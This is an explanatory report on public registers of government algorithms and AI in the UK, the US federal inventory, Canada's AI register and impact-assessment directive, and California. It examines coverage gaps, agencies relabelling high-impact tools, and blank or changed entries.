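The government has resisted putting the standard into law. When a member of the House of Lords raised the idea in 2023, the government replied that the standard was still evolving, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament. That was a fair point when there were only a few records to learn from, but it is weaker now that there are more than 130 and the template is in its fourth version.

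The Freedom of Information Act gives outsiders a stronger legal claim to information than the policy does. The exemptions are the same, so a department would generally have to release on request most of what it should have put in a record, if it holds the information. But a department can refuse a request that would cost too much to answer, while it cannot cite cost as a reason not to publish a record. A person also has to suspect that a tool exists before asking about it, which is much harder without a complete register.

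### Whether the records increase trust

According to the government's roadmap, the Government Digital Service completed an evaluation in March 2026 of how well the records increase public understanding of algorithmic tools and trust in the government's use of them. The roadmap describes the service as having "analysed published records" and gives no findings beyond "insights to inform the future" of public reporting. The government does not appear to have published the full design or the results, and its *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) for January to March does not mention the evaluation.

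Analysing records can establish whether they are clear and complete, but researchers would have to test them on readers to learn whether reading one increases people's understanding or their trust in the government. For example, they could show one group the CARS(V) record and another only the tool's name, then ask both how the Home Office sorts visa applications and whether they think it does so fairly. The evaluation may have included such a test that the roadmap's short description leaves out.

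Trust is also an odd measure of success for some records, because an honest account of a biased tool should make readers trust the tool less. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, who welcomes the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that the standard was not enough to earn trust in the government's use of AI. He wanted ministers and officials to explain which problems they expect particular tools to solve, and to ask different communities what limits they would set.

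*Designing transparency for government AI* sets out a different hope for the standard. It quotes the saying that nobody notices infrastructure until it fails, and argues that sharing information early will help keep "algorithmic infrastructure" routine and behind the scenes. This is reasonable if the aim is to prevent another exam scandal. But people also stop asking about software that stays behind the scenes, so the specialists whom the public wanted to read the records would have to keep reading them even when nothing seems wrong.

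## The United States federal inventory of AI uses

A statute requires United States federal agencies to list their uses of AI, whereas British departments publish their records under a government policy. The Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory had 3,611 entries for 2025, about two and a half times as many as the Dutch national register had in June 2026. Each entry describes one "use case", a particular purpose for which an agency uses or plans to use AI. Researchers have traced individual entries through several years of the inventory to see what happens to them after they are first published.

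### The legal duty and its exclusions

President Trump first required agencies to make these inventories in an executive order he signed in December 2020. Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, part of a large defence bill. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, decides what agencies must report. The 2024 inventory followed a memorandum that OMB issued in March 2024 under President Biden, and the 2025 inventory followed one from April 2025, under Trump.

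OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires agencies to list AI uses in development, on trial, in operation or recently retired, including AI embedded in another system or built by a vendor. When in doubt, agencies should include a use.

The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to submit an inventory. Other agencies leave out AI used in national security systems and in most basic and applied research, but they must list research AI that already controls or significantly influences a decision about individuals. They can withhold information from the public if the Freedom of Information Act allows it, but they must publish the rest of the entry. OMB does not let agencies withhold a use on the grounds that the public never deals with it directly or that disclosure would be embarrassing.

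The inventory also omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Trump launched in 2025, according to the think tank Brookings in *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which analyzes three years of inventories.

### Why the counts differ

The number of entries has risen fivefold in two years, and the number of questions has gone up and down. The first two rows below come from Das and colleagues, and the other two come from Brookings.

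| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 710 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Fields in the public file | 10 | 62 | 36 |
| Entries in the highest risk category | No category | 351 | 445 |
| Share of all entries | | 16.5% | 12.3% |

The inventory grew by 69% from 2024 to 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives the increase as 105% because it uses a 2024 total of 1,757. The article does not explain this lower total, which probably comes from an earlier version of the 2024 file, before OMB had added the last agencies' entries.

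Counts of the reporting agencies also differ. Brookings counts 41 for 2025, up from 21 in 2023, and includes only agencies with individual entries. Government Executive counts 56 "submitting agencies". The larger number probably includes agencies that told OMB they used no AI or that filled in only a separate form on common commercial AI, which 45 agencies completed.

Much of the growth comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, more than a quarter of the total increase. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop, a federal technology news site, that the agency's use of AI had not changed much, but that it had started listing research and development uses. The other agencies together still gained about 1,000 entries, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

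The total also differs from the number of AI systems in use. About 9% of the 2025 entries describe retired uses, and Brookings found that nearly 60% of entries with a known stage were still in trials or development. Some agencies, but not others, also listed statistical programming languages as separate uses.

### Agencies that published nothing

Many agencies did not follow the executive order in its first two years. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined public material from up to 220 federal agencies in October and November 2022. Roughly half or more had published no inventory, including some that demonstrably used machine learning. The researchers blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders, as well as vague instructions that sometimes left agencies unsure whether the order applied to them or what counted as AI.

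In a 2023 review cited by Das and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. Das and colleagues also cite a review by Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2025), which found that nearly half of agencies' plans for carrying out the 2024 memorandum did not explain how the agencies would make their inventories comprehensive.

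Compliance has improved a great deal since then, but at least one agency, the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, did not publish its first inventory until March 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its officials could not work out why there had been none before, because they lacked documentation and the responsible staff had changed. FedScoop reported that the agency had used machine learning to look for fraud in pandemic loans since at least 2021.

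In January 2026 the agency signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot project on fraud. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general found the new inventory was missing the agency's pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general thought the pandemic loan pilot belonged in the highest risk category. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The agency has since accepted all the inspector general's recommendations, including one to set up a proper process for collecting its AI uses.

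### Following an entry from year to year

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* is the most detailed study of how the entries change. A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the older text. Das and colleagues use the word because each year's inventory replaces the last, and readers have to piece the history together themselves.

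They first had to work out which entries described the same use. The public file for 2024 had no identifiers, and 704 of the 2025 entries had none either. A program therefore compared entries within each agency, starting with titles that were identical or nearly so, which linked 1,162 pairs between 2024 and 2025. For the remaining entries, it scored every possible pair:

score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity

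Each similarity ranges from 0 to 1. A bureau is an office within the agency. The program then selected the best set of one-to-one pairs as candidates, and the first author checked the most promising pairs by hand.

For example, the titles "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" had a similarity of 0.51, and their descriptions had a similarity of 0.18. If the bureaus matched perfectly, the score would be 0.72 × 0.51 + 0.20 × 0.18 + 0.08 × 1, or about 0.48, just enough for a manual check, and the reviewer rejected the pair. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" scored only slightly higher, at 0.51, because their descriptions had nothing in common, but the reviewer accepted them as the same use.

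The manual check added 170 pairs, for a total of 1,332. One person made these decisions, and no reference list exists to test them against. But 87% of the pairs came from the titles, so a few mistakes among the 170 would not change the results much. Missing pairs are a bigger problem, because the 1,332 pairs include only 62% of the 2024 entries. An agency that thoroughly rewrites an entry may well rename it too, so the study could have missed some of the largest changes.

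### Questions that disappeared

OMB cut the inventory form from 62 fields in 2024 to 36 in 2025. One of the dropped questions was whether the AI could, without direct human involvement, make a decision or take an action with a significant impact on rights or safety. More than 60% of the answers in 2024 were "no". The 2025 inventory lacks this information because the form had no field for it.

OMB also removed questions about whether agencies told people they were dealing with AI, whether people could opt out in favour of a human, and what agencies had done to detect differences in performance between demographic groups. It also dropped a question about documentation, which had revealed a weakness in 2024, when agencies reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries.

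Some of the changes improved the inventory. OMB added questions about fail-safes and about training for the people who operate high-impact AI. It also began asking agencies to choose techniques from a fixed list, and the share of entries that named a technique rose from 44.4% in 2023 to 99.3% in 2025 (the 2024 form had no such question). But the answers became less specific. In 2023 an official might have named regression, a fairly simple statistical method, or a convolutional neural network, which is much harder to inspect. The 2025 list has broad options such as "classical machine learning" and "computer vision".

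A shorter form is easier to complete, so an agency with hundreds of entries might reasonably welcome it. But someone who reads only the latest file cannot tell whether an agency stopped doing something or OMB stopped asking about it.

### The label that decides what an agency must disclose

For most entries, agencies do not have to answer the questions about safeguards. In the 2025 inventory, they had to put each use in one of three categories, and the category determined what else they had to report.

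| Category | Extra information required |
|---|---|
| High-impact | Nine fields on testing, impacts, monitoring, training, appeals and other safeguards, once the use is fully deployed |
| Presumed high-impact, but determined not to be | A written justification |
| Not high-impact | None |

A use is high-impact if its output serves as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The 2024 inventory had separate "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" labels for such uses. Das and colleagues matched 272 uses with one or both labels to entries in the 2025 inventory. Of these, 228 were labeled high-impact. Agencies no longer had to report safeguards for the other 44, about one in six.

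Agencies seldom explained these downgrades. They moved 16 of the 44 uses to the middle category, which requires a justification, and the other 28 straight to "not high-impact", which does not. They gave no reason for 18 of those 28. Requiring the least explanation for the largest downgrade is an odd design.

Brookings matched entries by agency and name and got almost the same rate. Of the earlier rights- or safety-impacting uses, 85% had kept the top label and 32 had lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The two groups reached similar results with different matching methods, which is good evidence that the pattern is real and that most uses kept an equivalent label.

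The written justifications are often uninformative. Across the 2025 inventory, 109 entries in the middle category included a justification, but there were only 69 different texts. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its justifications, repeating OMB's definition and stating that the use does not meet it. One of the 32 was for LexisNexis Accurint, which the department had called rights-impacting in 2024, even though the entry described the outputs in the same words in 2024 and 2025.

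Offices also apply the test differently. Two parts of the Justice Department listed PATTERN, which estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not. According to Brookings, earlier reports had linked PATTERN to decisions about early release. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) put tools in the middle category if their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection called similar tools high-impact.

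The phrase "principal basis" is probably too narrow for software that sorts cases. Under this test, a Dutch official could have argued that the childcare benefits model was not high-impact, since a person examined every claim it selected. American agencies could argue the same about many of their tools. The Social Security Administration, for instance, has one model that picks out disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can approve them quickly, and others that flag claims with a high likelihood of error. Das and colleagues found that agencies had classed almost half of the sorting tools in the inventory as high-impact. The questions about safeguards do not apply to the rest.

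Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. The British scope rule's test of "significant influence" is close to this.

It is less clear that the wording itself narrowed in 2025. Brookings describes the 2024 test as whether a use would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but Das and colleagues find "principal basis" in the 2024 memorandum as well. The two phrases may come from different parts of the memorandum. If so, some of the change could come from how agencies read the rule.

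New advice may take more uses out of the high-impact category. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). ICE had labelled its résumé-screening tool high-impact before retiring it earlier that summer.

A downgrade can also remove information that an agency has already published. In July 2026 Customs and Border Protection moved an identity-checking app for travellers out of the high-impact category and erased the answers about its safeguards without explanation. FedScoop found this by comparing the new inventory with the January version (*Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*). ICE likewise deleted the safeguard answers for a tool that reads licence plates when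 it changed the tool's status from deployed to pilot. Those answers had all been "in progress", so readers lost little, but the tool had been operating since September 2025.

### Answers that turned into blanks

An entry can lose information even when the question and the category stay the same. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs described in detail its Care Assessment Needs Score, which draws on patients' medical records and social circumstances. The department listed medical conditions, laboratory results, medications, health care use and vital signs among the data. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as features of the model, and said that the system did not involve personally identifiable information.

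All three answers were blank in the 2025 entry, although Das and colleagues found no sign that the system itself had changed. A reader could learn whether race affected the score from the 2024 file but not from the newer one. The older answers may not all have been correct. One was that the system involved no personal information, which is surprising for a system built on patients' records, although the department may have removed anything that identified the patients.

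These changes depended much more on the agency than on the system. Das and colleagues looked at 485 matched uses that had to answer the question about personal information in both years. Of these, 102 gained an answer, 100 of them at the Justice Department, which had left the question blank throughout the previous year. Another 90 lost one, 76 of them at Veterans Affairs. The gains and losses nearly cancel out, so they barely show in the overall share of blank answers. The inventory doesn't include reasons for the changes, but perhaps one office changed how it filled in the form, or a file lost a column on its way to OMB.

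Agencies sometimes replaced one answer with another. ICE used a tool called Hurricane Score to rate, from one to five, how likely a noncitizen was to abscond while living in the community during their case. ICE conceded that an inaccurate score might make that person's requirements stricter or more lenient.

| Subject | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives |
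| Country of origin | Among the demographic features | Not among them |
| Contesting an outcome | An established process | Law precludes an appeal |

ICE did not explain any of these changes. It may have stopped using country of origin, as the Dutch benefits agency eventually did with nationality, or it may only have stopped reporting it. The difference matters to the person being scored. The change in the answer about appeals is just as hard to interpret, because the 2024 question also covered fallback and escalation procedures, while the 2025 question covered only appeals.

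Das and colleagues recommend permanent identifiers, a public log of changed questions, and a stated reason whenever a use changes category. They also want the files to distinguish a forgotten answer from one that an agency has withheld or no longer has to give. Most of this would take little work, since OMB already asks for an identifier and each agency knows when it changes an entry.

### One form for everyday commercial AI

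Before 2025, an agency that used a commercial assistant to summarise reports was supposed to list that use as an entry and mark it as one of 19 common commercial tasks. For 2025, OMB moved these tasks, now 20, to a single form for each agency. They include drafting documents, sorting incoming email, transcribing meetings, writing code and unlocking phones. An agency confirms each task once, however many of its offices use AI for it.

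OMB's reason is that AI has become so common in office software that reporting every instance separately would be "impracticable". The law does not allow agencies to leave these uses out entirely, so the form is a compromise. Agencies must still make an individual entry for any use they consider high-impact.

The form gave a fuller picture of how common these tools are. In 2025, 86.7% of agencies reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports, compared with 39.0% the year before. The easier format must explain some of the increase, though use probably grew too.

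The inventory gives the least detail about the most widely used AI in government. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software, but the form had no questions about the data Copilot handles or who oversees it. An agency with ten Copilot users and one with 10,000 would give the same answer. The larger number is realistic, since an OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had each given at least 10,000 employees an AI chatbot.

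Copilot also appears in the main inventory, where Government Executive counted 102 uses of some version of it. Even so, an agency can report a task in bulk without saying what the task is for. Summarising a report on office furniture is harmless, but summarising a medical report in a disability claim could influence whether the claimant gets the benefit. The British scope rule separates such cases by purpose, while the American list relies on staff to notice when an everyday task has become high-impact and to report it separately.

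OMB was right not to ask for an entry for every email that an AI assistant drafts, because no agency could write them all. But it could have added a question to the form about whether staff use the tool on files about individual people.

### Safeguards for the high-impact uses

OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place for high-impact AI or stop using it. The required safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators and a way for people to appeal. Of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, 215 belonged to Veterans Affairs.

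In the consolidated file that OMB published that month, more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information, according to Brookings, which counted answers of "in progress" as missing. Das and colleagues found that agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 of these uses, or 44.9%, and reported that operator training was in place for only 18.1%. The Justice Department described training as in progress in all of its entries, and Veterans Affairs left the training question blank in all of its own.

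Some of the answers agencies did give were no more useful. For its résumé-screening tool, already in use, Homeland Security wrote that an impact assessment would identify the potential impacts. In many entries, the Justice Department answered each question about safeguards by referring to its "AI governance practices".

The figure of 102 is now out of date. Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the blanks. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that around the April deadline the department quietly published a new version of its inventory, with all nine fields completed for 90 deployed uses, including AI that helps review colonoscopies. It retired four other uses or moved them back to development, so the total matches the original 94. Veterans Affairs may have had the safeguards all along and not reported them, but a veteran reading the inventory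 between January and April could not have known whether it did.

Homeland Security did not publish its update until July, and the departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had not posted theirs when FedScoop checked in April. The State Department gave no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Energy Department relabelled two Copilot uses at a national laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system.

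These last changes may have been justified, since software for managing records does not obviously threaten anyone's rights. However, the rules make relabelling easier than admitting to a missing safeguard. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard only after a written risk assessment of that particular system. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Changing the label to "not high-impact" requires no public explanation. This may partly explain why FedScoop found hardly any waivers.

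### Who has used the inventory

Most known readers of the inventory are researchers, journalists and advocacy groups. Brookings used it, along with job advertisements and interviews with current and former staff, to study how AI is spreading through the government. It found that large agencies were expanding their use much faster than small ones, and that five agencies accounted for just over half of the 2025 entries. This kind of research needs only rough counts, which the inventory provides despite its blanks.

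Homeland Security has attracted the closest scrutiny. *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, an article on the law and policy website Just Security, found 158 active uses in the department's 2024 inventory, up from 67 the year before. The new inventory also clarified some inconsistencies in the previous version. *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, a piece on privacy from the think tank New America, used the same data and found that 23% of the department's uses involved personal information. For another 63%, mostly new or retired projects, the inventory did not record whether they did.

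Reporters have used the inventory to find tools they might otherwise have missed and to catch late disclosures. The July 2026 update showed that ICE had been using AI to translate in immigration interviews since June 2025, though in January the department had still listed this use as not yet deployed. FedScoop also found ELITE, a Palantir tool, in the January inventory. The department had decided that ELITE was not high-impact because its outputs were limited to address data. Outsiders could dispute that reasoning only because the middle category required the department to write it down.

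There is less evidence that this scrutiny changes what agencies do with AI. ICE had retired Hurricane Score by July 2026, after more than seven years, but gave no reason. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop she guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. Government auditors can put more pressure on an agency than a journalist can. The Small Business Administration promised both GAO and the inspector general that it would improve its reporting, and a House committee advanced a bill that would require the agency to report on its AI every year. GAO has also recommended that Homeland Security check the accuracy of what it submits.

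## Canada's federal AI register

Canada published its first federal AI register, a downloadable table of 409 systems from 42 bodies, on 28 November 2025. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets management rules for federal departments, compiled the register from information the government already had and asked departments to check it. American agencies, by contrast, have to report their AI uses on a set form.

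Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents the register as a way to tell Canadians where and how the government uses AI, and as a planning tool that should reduce duplication and help departments become more efficient. These aims require different information. A manager who hopes to reuse another department's translation software needs to know what it does and who built it, while someone whose application a department has refused needs to know whether software affected the decision and how to object.

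### What the first version contains

The register's fields suit the manager better. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, law professor Teresa Scassa counts 23 columns, including French and English versions of the same fields. They cover each system's name, department, purpose, main users, developer, vendor, status, capabilities, data sources and expected results. Departments also indicate whether they notify users about the system and whether it uses personal information. The register's format has no field for error rates, how officials check the output or how to appeal.

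The register includes systems that departments are still exploring or building. About 44% of the entries are in development and 39%, or roughly 160, are in use. The register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers and virtual assistants. It may also omit national security tools, according to *2026 AI Roundtable* (2026), notes from a meeting at MPAC, Ontario's property assessment corporation, where a federal official presented the register.

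The federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies, so about four-fifths of them have no entry. Some may not use AI, but a reader cannot tell these apart from bodies that use it and had nothing on file for the secretariat to collect.

### The older duty to assess automated decisions

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, introduced in 2019, is separate from the AI register and has a different scope. It requires a department to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before using an automated decision system. At the two highest of the assessment's four impact levels, a human has to make the final decision, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. Amendments in 2023 extended the directive to the government's internal services and required departments to publish the findings of peer reviews before launching a system.

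The directive applies to "administrative decisions", meaning decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* states that a system is covered even if it only gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation. The system does not have to use AI. A rule engine is covered if officials used their own judgement to write its rules, but not if it only applies a clear legal condition, such as a minimum age of 18. The earlier example of wages that arrive in April for work done in March would therefore fall under the directive if someone in the department noticed that the law had left the question open.

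The directive also has large exclusions. It applies to about 97 institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency. National security systems are exempt, although the government encourages departments to follow as much of the directive as they can. Systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 are exempt until the department significantly modifies them.

A system can therefore come under one instrument and not the other.

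| Example | AI register | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that staff use to draft documents | Listed | Not required |
| The tax agency's software for detecting fraudulent transactions | Listed | Not required |
| Border software in use since 1994 | Listed | Required only after a significant modification |
| New rule engine, without AI, that applies criteria officials devised | Outside a list of AI | Required |

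### How many assessments there are

World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that federal bodies had published 22 impact assessments, a count that Montreal AI Ethics Institute dates to August 2024. The Government of Canada has since released at least two more on its open data portal, one in November 2024 for a border agency app that uses facial recognition and another in August 2025 for facial recognition in the passport programme. If departments have withdrawn none, the total is at least 24.

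Even if each of these 24 assessments matched a different entry, they would cover only 6% of the register. This does not necessarily mean that departments broke the rules, because many entries describe unfinished systems or tools that make no decisions about people. To judge compliance, readers would need to know how many of the roughly 160 systems in use required an assessment, but the register has no field for that. Scassa recommends adding links to the assessments, which should be easy because every entry already has an identifier.

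*Bureaucratic Silences*, a study of the register by Das, Tessono, Ahmed and Guha, found few signs of completed assessments among the entries. It also cites an independent list of 303 automated tools in Canada, compiled by Western University researcher Joanna Redden in Ontario. Only about 12 of those tools (4%) had a public assessment. Biometric Update reports that federal agencies used 95% of the tools. The 4% figure has the same weakness as the 6% figure, because the list may include tools that are older than the directive or outside its scope. But both figures are low enough that the government should explain which systems it considers exempt.

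Redden's list could also be used to check the register's coverage. *Bureaucratic Silences* did not compare the two, but it looked for Chinook, the immigration officers' tool for reading visa files, and found no entry under that name. The immigration department has objected to descriptions of Chinook as AI, so the tool may be missing because the register covers only AI. Whatever the reason, the Iranian visitor whose refusal went to the Federal Court could search the register for the best-known tool in Canadian visa processing and not find it.

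### How the researchers read the entries

The four researchers, some of whom also worked on the study of the American inventory, treated each entry as a short official text and examined what it covered and left out. They used an existing framework for public-sector algorithms with three dimensions, each with three elements.

| Dimension | What the researchers looked for | What entries often lacked |
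|---|---|---|
| The software's role | Data, type of support for decisions, uncertainty | The origin of the data, likely errors |
| The organisation around it | Resources, administration and training, laws and policies | How staff learn to interpret the output, who reviews it |
| The official's judgement | Expertise, values, rules of thumb | How an officer checks a score or a flag |

The first author labelled recurring patterns in the entries, and then all four authors discussed and revised the labels. On uncertainty, the entries fell into three groups. The first group openly described a pilot or an experiment. The second presented the software as dependable even though its task was error-prone. For example, one system uses computer vision to verify the identity documents of people applying for a social insurance number. Its entry explains that this happens "when certain criteria are met",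 but not what might go wrong with a blurred photograph or a new kind of forgery. The third group did not mention uncertainty.

The researchers did not calculate how often they would independently give an entry the same label, so another team might classify the entries differently. Their counts of users, data practices and developers are more reliable because they come directly from the register's fields. Government employees are the intended users of 86.3% of the systems. Departments reported that 21.4% of the systems use personal information, and did not specify the data practices for 24.4%, or about 100 systems. In-house teams built 43.3% and outside vendors built 38.1%, including 46 systems from Microsoft.

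### A name search at the border

SSAName3, a search tool at the Canada Border Services Agency, draws on more personal data than any other registered system. It uses 28 personal information banks, which are collections of records that the government can search by a person's name or another identifier. The agency has used the tool since 1994. The agency's *Information Technology (IT) projects with a budget of more than $1 million* (2025) describes the tool's use in "mission-critical" risk queries that identify travellers and businesses.

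SSAName3 uses fuzzy matching, which finds records even when a name is misspelled or recorded differently. A search for "Catherine MacDonald" could also bring up "Katherine McDonald". The *Application and Database Design Guide* from Informatica, its maker, lists three core functions. One generates index keys for a name, another gives the ranges of keys to search, and the last compares the records and returns a match score and a match decision. The same product supports searches in a California child welfare system, according to CWDS's glossary entry *SSANAME3*.

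A border agency has to decide how similar two names must be to count as a match. If it requires near-identical spelling, it will miss people it is looking for, and if it is more lenient, it will flag people who have similar names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 travellers cross in a day, ten of them are on a watch list, and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 100 travellers who are not on the list and at most ten who are, so more than 90% of the flags would be wrong. This could still be a good system if officers quickly rule out the false matches by checking dates of birth, but it would be a bad one if they treat a match as grounds for suspicion.

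The register has almost nothing on this point. *Bureaucratic Silences* notes that the entry describes data that the software has indexed, scored and ranked but does not make clear whether a flag is advice to the officer or automatically triggers a further check. The agency may have good reasons to keep its matching threshold secret, but it could explain how officers confirm a match, since that would not help anyone evade the search.

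An impact assessment might supply the missing information. According to the government's guide, the directive covers fuzzy matching when an officer sees the results, but SSAName3 is exempt because it is 26 years older than the cut-off date. The border agency is spending $34.7 million to streamline the software, and the work is due to finish in January 2027. If the project improves the software's analytical capabilities, then under the guide the software would count as a new system and need an assessment, unless the agency classes it as a national security system. If the agency only moves the software to different servers, it would remain exempt.

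### One chatbot for the whole government

CANChat is a chatbot for federal employees that drafts, summarises and translates text. *Bureaucratic Silences* attributes it to Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, but Shared Services Canada, which provides IT to other departments, says in *Using CANChat* that it developed the chatbot. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, dates the first version to 2023. The register shows that several other bodies have adopted or adapted it, including Indigenous Services and Library and Archives Canada.

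CANChat has since spread much further. In April 2026, Shared Services Canada's *SSC’s CANChat brings innovation to life at CIRNAC* reported that 23 departments were using it and called such tools "part of everyday workflows". A wider rollout was due to begin in July and continue until the whole government had access. Shared Services Canada's *GC AI Platform* describes CANChat as one application on a shared platform that departments can "plug into" without building anything themselves.

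CANChat is becoming infrastructure in Star and Ruhleder's sense, which makes the register a weaker record of what departments do. A department that receives CANChat with its other IT services may have no project of its own to report, as with AI that arrives inside office software. CANChat also lets users switch between language models from outside suppliers, so the model producing summaries could change while the department's entry stayed the same.

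So far the harm from this is hypothetical. Shared Services Canada forbids CANChat users to enter personal or sensitive information, and requires an expert to check the output before anyone uses it professionally. An employee who follows these rules cannot use CANChat to summarise a benefit claim. But Shared Services Canada also promises the public "better, faster decisions" in *CANChat*, and the register does not record whether staff follow the rules. Some AI use has no entry in the register. Stephen Burt, then the federal chief data officer, told The Logic that many public servants were already using ChatGPT and other AI tools for their work.

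### Reliable tools or contestable decisions

*Bureaucratic Silences* concludes that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and not as "contestable decision-making". There is good evidence that the register neglects contestability. An entry can describe software that scores travellers without explaining how a traveller could dispute the score, because the form has no field for it. The claim that the register presents AI as reliable is less convincing, because the paper also reports many entries that openly describe pilots and experiments, and nearly half of the systems are still in development.

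The finding that most systems are internal also needs care, because the 86.3% describes who uses the software, not whom it affects. Nobody outside the government needs a way to contest a tool that helps programmers write code. But the border agency's Travel Compliance Indicator, which the study discusses among the registered systems, is also a tool for government staff. *Travellers to Canada face AI screening* (Moosapeta, 2025) explains that it gives people arriving at six undisclosed land crossings a "compliance score" that helps officers decide whom to examine further. The directive's test would better separate these two kinds of tool, and the register could adopt it by asking whether an official sees the output while deciding a case.

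The study provides less evidence about what happens inside offices. The researchers suggest that software flags may narrow officers' judgement, and that managers may start to assess staff by how many cases they process. Both are plausible, but the researchers only read register entries and did not observe or interview anyone. A department could train its officers thoroughly without its entry mentioning this, since the register has no field for training. The researchers acknowledge that they studied disclosure and not how the systems perform.

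They also suggest that such gaps are a general property of registers. That seems too strong, because the Dutch form already has fields for human intervention and impact assessments. Canadian officials could add the same fields. The officials released the first version as a "minimum viable product", a rough draft meant to attract comments, and held a public consultation from January to March 2026. The government planned to publish a report on the responses that fall.

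The second version is due by the end of 2026, and in June the government reported that a draft was on schedule. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* promises a register with information on how each model was trained, how departments measure success and look for bias, and who is accountable. If the government delivers all of this, the register will fill many of the gaps the researchers found. The plan does not specifically promise information on how to challenge a decision.

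## Inventories in California and New York City

California's first inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, published in January 2025, had no entries, compared with 409 in Canada's first federal register. Yet California's prisons and its unemployment agency had both used software to score people. New York City started with a much broader legal definition, and the task force applying it struggled to tell which programs it covered.

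### What California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (AB 302, 2023) requires the state's Department of Technology to report every year on the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose.

A system must meet two definitions to be listed. First, it must be an automated decision system, which the law defines as a process based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace an official's discretion and materially affect people. Calculators and databases do not count. Second, the system must be high-risk, which means that the decisions have a "legal or similarly significant effect", including decisions about access to housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice.

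The law leaves out the courts, the Legislature, the University of California and most state boards. For each system on the list, the inventory must describe the decision, the alternatives, any research on how well the system works, the data and the safeguards. These requirements are demanding, but they apply only once an agency has decided that its system is high-risk.

### From no systems to six

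The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) confirms that no agency reported a high-risk system. The department contacted 204 agencies, and 198 replied. Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, later requested the underlying data and received a single spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency, according to their CalMatters opinion piece, *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026).

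The state's chief technology officer, Jonathan Porat, told CalMatters (2025), a Californian news site, that it was up to agencies to interpret the law. His department might know that an agency had a contract for software, but not whether or how the agency used it. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing the state's consequential algorithms under a different bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Porat could not fully reconcile this estimate with what agencies had reported, but suggested that they might be considering systems for the future.

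The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), came out in June, about five months after the legal deadline. It lists six systems in use. Three belong to the corrections department, two to the California State University and one to the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits. The inventory also includes a tool in development that checks whether cannabis packaging appeals to children, and an abandoned experiment in screening job applications.

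The technology department attributed the longer list to closer questioning of agencies, according to *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters story republished by LAist. But the department interviewed only agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Such interviews can identify systems that don't belong on the list, but they are unlikely to find systems that agencies left out.

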